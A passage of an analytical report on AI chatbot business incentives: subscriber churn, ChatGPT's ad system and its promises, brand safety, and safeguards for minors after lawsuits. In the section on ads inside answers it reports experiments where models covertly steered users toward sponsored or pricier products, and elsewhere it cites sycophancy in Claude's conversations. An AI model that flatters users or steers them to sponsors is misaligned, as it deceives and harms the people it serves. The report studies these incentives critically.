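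Milder versions are harder to classify. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with another question. Such questions could be a sign of good listening or of a company's wish for longer sessions.

Long sessions are a poor sign of benefit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab linked extended daily use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes for users. Both findings are correlations, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

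### When subscribers leave

Subscribers also leave when a chatbot is wrong or a rival is better, which gives developers a reason to spend on accuracy. YipitData used receipts to follow 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 24.7% of them had kept only Claude and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. The receipts don't show why, though Claude's strength in coding is a likely reason.

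These people may not have been trying to avoid flattery. Willison quotes a May 2026 study in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A programmer finds out within minutes that code doesn't run, but someone who gets bad advice about a marriage may never learn that it was bad, and so has no reason to cancel.

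When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, some users protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. Even if all of them had been paying $20 a month and had quit, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year, less than it now earns in a day.

A less flattering default model could cost far more, because it affects every subscriber. Suppose it raised monthly cancellations from 4% to 4.2%. The average subscriber on a $20 monthly plan would then pay $476 before cancelling, down from $500, and the developer would lose about $1.2 billion across 50 million subscribers. The research needed to make the model more honest would probably cost much less.

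## Advertising in AI assistants

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. Adults on the free plan and the $8 Go plan see ads below some answers, while Plus, Pro and business customers don't. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the steps, and Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages. Suppose someone has spent six messages planning a new kitchen:

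1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model trained for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Other programs check whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to interest the user. They also apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates.
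4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check drops the ad if it is inappropriate or arrives too late.
6. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the labelled ad appears below the answer.

If the user has left personalisation on, the system can also draw on past chats.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls the fourth step a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" but doesn't give the formula. The usual version multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If a cabinet maker bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a bank bids $5 for the same spot with a relevance of 0.5, the cabinet maker scores 3.6 and the bank scores 2.5. The cabinet maker wins and pays $2.78 a click, because 2.78 × 0.9 is about 2.5. Both bids are within the $3 to $5 a click that OpenAI suggests advertisers start with.

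ChatGPT's ad system uses different models and code from the system that writes the answers, so an ad failure doesn't delay a reply. This separation is decent evidence that advertisers can't alter an answer while ChatGPT is writing it, but weaker evidence that advertising doesn't influence training. OpenAI could keep the two systems apart and still release a new model partly because users who tried it clicked on more ads.

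### Growth so far and the forecast for 2030

ChatGPT's advertising has grown quickly, though probably not as quickly as OpenAI told investors it would. Its annualized run rate reached $100 million in under two months, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026), and $1 billion by August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), which reports her remarks, warns that the $3 billion figure may be a seasonal peak. Judging by third-quarter revenue, ads now bring in about 5% to 7.5% of OpenAI's total.

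OpenAI forecast $2.5 billion of advertising revenue for 2026, according to a source who spoke to Axios. The year's total would be about $1.3 billion even if ads had earned money at the August rate from launch through August, at the annualized rate of $2 billion from September to November, and at the annualized rate of $3 billion throughout December.

The same forecast rises to $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. It assumes that 2.75 billion people will use OpenAI's products each week by then, which implies ad revenue of about $36 a year per weekly user, compared with about $2.50 at the December run rate. Meta earned about $48 per daily user from ads in 2024, so $36 is conceivable. But Axios (2026) also reports that WPP Media, which buys ads for large companies, expects $100 billion for all generative AI ads worldwide in 2030, so OpenAI would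 need either that whole market or a much bigger one to meet the forecast.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI made four main promises when the test began. Ads would not influence answers. Advertisers would see only totals, such as views and clicks, and not anyone's chats. OpenAI would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or who its software predicted were under 18. Ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics".

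By August, OpenAI was already allowing some health and finance ads, and it had changed its advertising rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). Allowing these ads doesn't necessarily break the promise, because a gym ad below a recipe is different from a drug ad below a question about symptoms. In October, OpenAI said its filters help keep ads out of conversations that are emotionally vulnerable, sensitive or otherwise unsuitable (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether a language model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. A question can be sensitive without mentioning a sensitive topic, for example when someone leaving a violent partner asks about cheap flights.

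Outsiders have mainly checked where ads appear and who sees them. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes ads that got clicks at a reasonable rate but ran beside unrelated subjects. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. The main evidence on trust comes from OpenAI itself, which reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but didn't say what the metrics were.

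Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a test of the company's most important promise about ads, that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. A basic test would be fairly cheap. A researcher could ask the same shopping questions from free and paid accounts and count how often ChatGPT recommends companies that advertise. Detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 12% would take roughly 3,800 answers from each kind of account. This comparison wouldn't catch a change to the model that both groups use, so the researcher would also need to compare answers from before and after a company started advertising.

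### What advertising rewards

Advertising lets a developer earn money from free users' messages, which would otherwise only be an expense. Suppose advertisers pay $4 a click and 1% of the people who see an ad click on it, so each ad shown earns 4 cents. If ads appear below one answer in ten, the average answer earns 0.4 cents. Longer conversations with free users then make money for a developer whose answers cost 0.3 cents each, but still lose money for one whose answers cost 0.5 cents.

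These figures are invented, but they suggest that the subject of a conversation matters more than its length. If half the answers in a conversation about kitchens carry an ad, each answer earns 2 cents on average, or five times as much. *Artificial Influence* (Burch, 2026) similarly compares someone looking for furniture ideas with someone solving a trigonometry problem. A developer that wants more advertising revenue should therefore want more shopping conversations, and it could get them by making its chatbot slightly more likely to suggest purchases.

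If a user has a dripping tap, the best answer may be to replace a washer that costs 50 cents, which ends the conversation. An answer that compares new taps gives several companies a reason to bid for ad space. OpenAI could move from the first kind of answer towards the second without any advertiser's involvement, by counting ad revenue when it compares two versions of a model. This would be a small technical step, because developers already use people's ratings and habits in training and release decisions. Burch quotes a similar warning from Google's founders, who predicted while they were still students that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

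Advertising also makes personal data more valuable. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that a chatbot can learn more about what people want to buy than a search engine can, because people write at length and refine what they want. When a conversation has nothing to do with shopping, the developer can use data that advertisers have collected elsewhere. The student with the trigonometry problem might then see an ad for running shoes because they visited a shoe shop's website. OpenAI already offers advertisers a "pixel", code that reports what people do on the advertiser's site, and lets advertisers target custom audiences.

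The main restraint on favouring advertisers in the chatbot's answers is that people may stop trusting it, and OpenAI would then lose subscribers as well as ad views. Burch quotes Altman as saying in June 2025 that changing the model's output for whoever pays more would be "a trust-destroying moment". This restraint works best against bias that users can see, and someone who buys a new tap on the chatbot's advice may never find out that a new washer would have fixed the old one.

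### Brand safety and the record of social media

Advertising also gives developers a reason to pay for content filters. Advertisers want brand safety, meaning that their ads don't appear beside harmful or embarrassing content. OpenAI lets some advertisers list "negative phrases" to avoid, and is developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check where advertisers' ads run. Digiday's *OpenAI is building the ad tech stack it's currently borrowing* found that OpenAI was recruiting a trust and safety employee for ads.

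A brand-safety filter mainly protects the advertiser. If a user writes about suicide, the filter can remove an ad for kitchen cabinets, but this doesn't improve the chatbot's reply. The developer could also use the filter to prompt a more careful reply, at little extra cost once advertisers have paid for the software.

Social media companies have faced this pressure from advertisers for years, and their record is mixed. In March 2017, *The Times* of London reported that YouTube was running well-known brands' ads beside extremist videos. The British government and the advertising agency Havas withdrew their ads, and large American companies including AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson followed. YouTube first stopped placing ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. A second wave of advertisers left in November over predatory comments on videos of children. The next month, YouTube's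 chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that in 2018 Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules.

Governments were also pressing YouTube about terrorist videos, so advertisers weren't the only cause. But the company announced both changes soon after losing business, and the second involved hiring people to deal with harmful videos as well as moving ads away from them.

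Facebook's advertisers had less effect. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies joined Stop Hate for Profit, a boycott organised by civil rights groups. Facebook agreed to an outside audit of its controls for advertisers and tightened some rules on hateful content, but its revenue in the next quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. Its 100 largest advertisers supplied only 16% of revenue, and most of the rest came from millions of smaller businesses that had few other ways to reach customers as cheaply. Facebook had already increased its safety and security staff from about 10,000 to 35,000 between 2017 and 2019, mainly in response to the scandal over Russian interference in the 2016 election.

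Twitter, later renamed X, cut its safety staff before its advertising revenue fell. In the seven months after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it cut its trust and safety staff by 30%, or about 1,200 people, and the engineers among them by 80%, according to figures that X gave Australia's online safety regulator. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. X later announced a moderation centre with about 100 staff, far fewer than it had cut.

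In August 2024, X also sued an advertisers' association over an alleged boycott, and the association closed its brand-safety group within days. The research firm Emarketer forecast in 2025 that X's advertising revenue would grow that year for the first time since the takeover, to about $2.3 billion, roughly half the 2021 level. Emarketer thought some companies were returning because they feared legal or political trouble if they stayed away. If so, they came back without getting the old level of moderation.

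These cases suggest that advertisers can get a platform to spend more on moderation when a few large brands provide much of its revenue and its owner cares about losing them. ChatGPT's advertisers are becoming more like Facebook's. OpenAI said it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Most campaigns are priced per click or designed to produce sales, and small and medium-sized businesses provide what OpenAI calls "a material share" of the revenue. A plumber who pays $3 a click probably cares more about getting customers than about what else ChatGPT says.

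Advertisers are also harder to embarrass when their ads appear in private conversations. A journalist could search YouTube for extremist videos and photograph the ads beside them. On ChatGPT, the journalist would have to provoke a bad conversation or wait for a user to share one. Advertisers can't inspect the conversations, so they have to rely on OpenAI and checkers such as DoubleVerify.

For now, OpenAI probably gives up little revenue by keeping ads away from sensitive conversations, because it has unsold ad space. It has signed deals with two advertising software companies to fill that space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. If demand grows enough to fill most of it, each excluded conversation will cost OpenAI more revenue, and the company will be more tempted to narrow its definition of "sensitive".

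### Experiments on ads inside answers

ChatGPT's ads sit below the answer. Researchers have mostly studied a more worrying design, in which the model promotes products in the answer itself.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies. They gave each of 179 people a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. People struggled to notice the unlabelled ads and rated those replies more highly. After learning about the ads, participants called them manipulative and intrusive. A developer that looked only at ratings could therefore conclude that unlabelled ads had improved its product.

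Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured whether such promotion changes what people choose. They asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, which gave sponsored books better positions, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

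Most people didn't notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce it. When the researchers told the model to conceal the steering, fewer than 10% of people detected it. These effects are very large for advertising, but the choice of a free e-book is easy to influence. People would probably resist more when making an expensive purchase, such as an $8,000 kitchen.

Models will also do this kind of selling. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company's interest in a sponsor conflicted with the user's interest. In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored alternatives in 94%. Both models are about a year old and newer ones may behave better, but a company could train a model to favour its sponsors.

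None of these experiments tested ChatGPT's ads, and a labelled box below an independent answer should have much less influence than a chatbot that argues for a product. But OpenAI is moving some of its advertising closer to the design in the experiments. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after they click on an ad. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users in ChatGPT.

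A Sponsored Agent doesn't break the promise about answers, because the user has left ChatGPT's own answer and knowingly started talking to a business, much like a customer talking to a shop assistant. But the e-book experiment suggests that knowing about the sponsorship may not protect users much. Rules on what a Sponsored Agent may say, such as a requirement to give the full price or to admit when a cheaper product would do, could matter more than the label.

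### Should an assistant carry ads?

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for free access. The great majority of ChatGPT users have no subscription, and many probably couldn't afford one. OpenAI says advertising helps it run the free and Go plans quickly and reliably, and lets it offer more capable models to people who pay little or nothing. Altman called ads a "last resort" in 2024, but a company can reasonably change its mind after its free service grows to hundreds of millions of users.

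The argument is right about the need for money, but ads don't yet supply much of it. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, when it had about 800 million free users, according to Burch. If free users caused the whole loss, each cost about $17 over six months, or $34 a year. This overstates the cost, since much of the loss came from developing new models, and computing has become cheaper since then. Still, the $2.50 a year that ads now bring in per user probably pays for only part of the free service. OpenAI will therefore be under pressure to show more ads or charge advertisers more for each one.

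Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the test began. In a *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*, Hitzig wrote that ads are not immoral in themselves and that AI is expensive to run, but objected to OpenAI's strategy. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. Hitzig called the result an "archive of human candor" and warned that advertising based on it could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

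Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but worried that later ones would not, because advertising revenue would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. Facebook had promised early users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then abandoned much of this. The changes to OpenAI's rules on health and finance ads partly fit Hitzig's prediction, but its central promise about answers appears to have held so far.

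Hitzig also rejected the choice between ads and a service that only wealthy people can afford. Businesses that profit from AI could pay a surcharge to subsidise free users, as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and poor households. If a developer does sell ads, an independent body could have binding power over how it uses conversations, or users could control their data through a trust or cooperative. The surcharge is the most relevant of these proposals to safety spending, because it would fund free access without making conversations more valuable to advertisers. But a developer that adopted it alone would have to charge its business customers more than its rivals do.

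Five days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised that Claude would stay free of ads. *Claude Is a Space to Think* (2026) rules out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users didn't ask for. In Anthropic's example, when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can look for causes such as stress or habits, but ads would also give it a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to prolong conversations, although the most useful conversation may be a short one.

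Anthropic then advertised the promise in a Super Bowl commercial that mocked chatbots with ads. Altman called the campaign dishonest because the commercial showed ads inside a conversation, a kind of ad OpenAI had said it would never run. He also described Claude as an expensive product for rich people. He had a point about the commercial, but the remark about rich people was less fair because Claude has a free plan, although Anthropic serves far fewer free users than OpenAI.

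Anthropic's promise not to show ads costs it relatively little. It earns most of its revenue from businesses, which wouldn't want ads in the tools their staff use, and its smaller free audience would attract less advertising. Anthropic also said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the policy, so the promise isn't permanent. Keeping the promise would be stronger evidence of principle if Anthropic had a consumer business as large as OpenAI's and was losing money on it.

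Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). But it was already placing ads in and around the AI-written answers on its search pages. Google can wait to put ads in Gemini because its other advertising revenue can pay for the assistant. It also has less reason than most companies to reject ads on principle. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2025 that advertising had helped Google's products reach billions of people and that Gemini would concentrate on subscriptions that year.

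Meta can earn advertising money from an assistant without showing ads in it. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking might later see an ad for boots on Instagram. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics for this purpose, but people who use Meta AI can't opt out. Meta therefore has much the same reason as OpenAI to want conversations to be long, personal and about things to buy.

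## Harm to minors and vulnerable users

People rarely cancel a subscription because a chatbot handled a crisis badly, and many people in crisis never paid for one. The risk of losing sales therefore gives developers little reason to spend money on helping people in crisis. Lawsuits give them a stronger reason, and families and state governments have filed dozens since October 2024.

### From percentages to people

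OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The shares are tiny, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time and has more than a billion now. The last column assumes that the shares haven't changed.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
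|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. OpenAI warns that small differences in method could change the figures a lot because these conversations are so rare.

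People in distress are also expensive to find because they make up such a small share of users. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.5 million users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1.35 million people correctly and about 10 million wrongly, so almost nine out of ten flags would be false alarms.

False alarms cost money when flagged conversations go to a model that is more expensive to run. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company said this model applied its safety rules more consistently.

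Suppose a reply to a rerouted message costs ten times as much as an ordinary one. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Rerouting only those messages would add 0.45% to the cost of answering users, but with nine false alarms for every correct flag, it would add 4.5%. If OpenAI had spent its whole $7.5 billion cost of revenue in 2025 on answering users, rerouting would have added about $34 million without false alarms and $340 million with them.

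OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating real ones or advising on the approach. The company estimated that the new version broke its rules for such conversations 65% less often each on suicide and self-harm and on psychosis and similar conditions, and about 80% less often on emotional reliance. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer bad replies from the new version than from the older GPT-4o.

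OpenAI made these measurements itself, using its own definition of a good reply, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The previous version's scores may be more informative. On deliberately hard test conversations, it followed the rules 77% of the time on suicide, 50% on emotional reliance and 27% on psychosis and other severe symptoms. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm before release, but only now added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests.

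### The lawsuits and what followed them

Character.AI, whose app lets users talk with customisable characters, was the first chatbot company to face a prominent case. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). About a year later, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. It had previously allowed minors to have romantic and therapeutic conversations, according to eWeek's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*.

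OpenAI responded faster when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April 2025, sued it that August, alleging that ChatGPT was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were. It published a plan for the next 120 days on September 2 and launched parental controls by the end of the month.

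OpenAI faced other pressure that summer besides the Raine case. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that earlier in August, researchers from a campaign group had posed as 13-year-olds and received harmful advice about half the time. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, then opened an inquiry into chatbots and children. Days later, OpenAI promised a separate experience for users under 18, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*. The company had already mentioned extra protections for teenagers between the Raine suit and the inquiry.

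More private suits followed, including seven in November 2025 over psychological harm. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and less than two weeks later the company confirmed that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating it. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits.

| Pressure | Safeguards already in place | Safeguards that came later |
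|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | Minors could have open-ended chats | Ban on those chats for under-18s, late 2025 |
| Raine family sues OpenAI, August 2025 | Release tests on suicide and self-harm | Crisis routing and parental controls, September 2025; retrained model, October 2025 |
| Seven private suits against OpenAI, November 2025 | Everything above; age prediction promised | Age prediction, January 2026 |
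| Kentucky sues Character.AI, January 2026 | Ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Company and families' lawyers promise to keep working on youth safety |
| Florida sues OpenAI, June 2026 | Parental controls, crisis routing, age prediction | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 |
| Eight states sue OpenAI, October 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Too early to say |

A safeguard introduced after a lawsuit was not necessarily a response to it. The timing suggests a link most strongly in the Raine case, because OpenAI published its plan about a week after the suit. It is much weaker evidence in the Florida case. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a product with stricter content rules, study tools, break reminders and new alerts for parents, and the company had probably been working on much of it before Florida sued 11 weeks earlier.

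The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. The states also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, to increase engagement and make users dependent.

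OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It has a reasonable point about timing, because all the states' allegations may concern events before ChatGPT for Teens, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes. But the states doubt that the new version is any safer.

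### Guessing a user's age

Protections for teenagers work only if the developer knows who is a teenager. ChatGPT asks new users for their age, but a 13-year-old can claim to be 19. Since January 2026, OpenAI has therefore also used a model to estimate age from signals such as how old the account is, when the person uses it and what they talk about.

ChatGPT automatically applies the teen protections if the age-prediction model classifies a user as probably under 18. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. OpenAI's promise not to show ads to minors depends partly on the same estimate.

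The only published error rate comes from a leak. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system classed about 12% of minors as adults and that around 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If that rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. The system may have improved since then.

ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who didn't want to prove their age. OpenAI hasn't published how often this happens, so outsiders can't tell whether it set the threshold for treating a user as a minor mainly to protect minors or to avoid annoying adults.

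Mistaking adults for minors might not cost OpenAI much. Suppose the system misclassifies 1% of 900 million adults, one in ten of those 9 million people pays $17 a month, and 5% of those subscribers cancel. OpenAI would lose about $9 million a year in subscriptions, plus some advertising revenue. But if catching most of the remaining minors meant misclassifying 10% of adults, the subscription loss would rise to about $90 million a year.

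The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's age prediction in September 2026 for its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Adult testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle school, puberty and needing lifts from their parents. In some prompts, they said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated that age correctly in its replies, but it never moved an account to the teen version.

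This was a small test, and a system that looks at months of habits may need more than a week. But it is hard to see why an account should stay in the adult version after its user has said they are 13, especially since OpenAI had promised in September 2025 to use the under-18 version whenever it was unsure.

Mistaking a minor for an adult matters more when the adult version of a product is riskier. OpenAI planned an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic conversations, and its council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. One concern was that the feature could produce a "sexy suicide coach", according to Sherwood News. OpenAI later postponed the feature indefinitely, saying it wanted to focus on other products.

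### Alerting a parent

A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about serious danger. Jackson (2025) explains in *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* that software first flags a conversation and trained staff then review it. OpenAI aims to send the alert within an hour. The alerts at first covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders in August 2026.

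The institute tried to find out what triggers the alerts. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and posed as teenagers with explicit suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert.

OpenAI objected that the accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and said that most of the testing may have ended before the controls were fully active. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others hadn't, but it didn't report how many were in each group. The three-hour delay could therefore explain many of the missing alerts, but not all.

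It can't explain the results from the institute's longer tests. On one linked account before the August launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for crisis help. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first such message. On another account after the launch, 251 serious prompts produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those subjects. The alerts came faster but were still rare, and they didn't include the time of the conversation.

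Staff costs might be one reason for a developer to wait for repeated signs that a teenager is at risk. Suppose a tenth of ChatGPT's 100 million users under 18 have linked a parent's account, and 0.15% of those, or 15,000 teenagers, show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If the software also raises nine false alarms for each of them, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each case, OpenAI needs about 625 full-time reviewers. With one false alarm for each real case it needs 125, but software that flags so few cases would probably also miss more teenagers who need help.

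Privacy is another reason for caution, since a false alarm could reveal a teenager's secrets to an abusive parent. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him might not have helped.

### What the harm costs

No company seems to have published what it spends on these safeguards. OpenAI says how many clinicians it consulted and how many replies they reviewed (more than 1,800 by psychiatrists), but doesn't give a budget. The clinicians were probably a small part of the cost. Even if three people each spent 20 minutes on every reply at $200 an hour, reviewing those 1,800 replies would have cost about $360,000. Engineers, computing power and the staff who check alerts must cost far more.

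The settlement amounts are also undisclosed. Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with several families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). ABC 17 News counts four cases besides Garcia's, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and says the terms weren't immediately available.

Google was a defendant because it had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and had hired its founders. The families argued that it had played a substantial part in developing the product. Suing Google resembles Shavell's remedy of extending liability to a party with more money.

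The best public guide to what an AI developer could owe is a social media settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram, Fortune reports. Meta also agreed to stronger protections for children. The settlement is almost twice OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

Suppose OpenAI's managers saw a 10% chance of a settlement a tenth as large as Meta's. The expected cost would be $180 million, so safeguards that halved the chance would be worth $90 million, not counting the benefit to users. That could pay for the 625 reviewers in the example above for a year, if each cost less than $144,000.

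Most harm never reaches a court, though. About 1.5 million people show signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT in a week. If its replies made things seriously worse for one in 10,000 of them, that would be 150 people a week, or 7,800 a year. By comparison, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits. Families may not find the conversations, and those who do must persuade a court that the chatbot contributed to the death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes plaintiffs still finding out whether the developer can be held legally responsible.

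### Real safety or narrow fixes?

On an optimistic reading, lawsuits make products safer in general. Character.AI's ban is the clearest example, because the company gave up a central part of its product for a whole group of users. OpenAI's October 2025 update also went further than the Raine case required. That case was about suicide, but test scores improved most on psychosis and other severe symptoms. OpenAI made the update before the seven November suits.

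In late 2025 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that the companies had concentrated on suicide prevention, but that their chatbots still handled anxiety, depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis badly. This fits a theory that developers fix what could get them sued. But suicide is also the most urgent of these problems, so developers might well have started there even without the threat of lawsuits.

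For the institute's 2026 test, psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for crisis help, and testers sent them to ChatGPT from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

| Subject of the prompts | Replies naming a crisis hotline, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
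| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

These figures make OpenAI's results look worse than they were. A hotline isn't always the best referral, and the share of replies that offered any kind of professional help fell only from 77% to 74%. The share that told the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and the institute's clinicians judged many of the answers sound. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the declines.

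The pattern only partly fits the idea that OpenAI aimed its fixes at lawsuits. ChatGPT named a hotline most often in replies about suicide, the subject of the best-known cases. But after the launch it named one less often in replies about psychosis, even though several of the suits involve delusions. OpenAI may have lost some referrals simply by shortening ChatGPT's replies, since their average length fell by about half.

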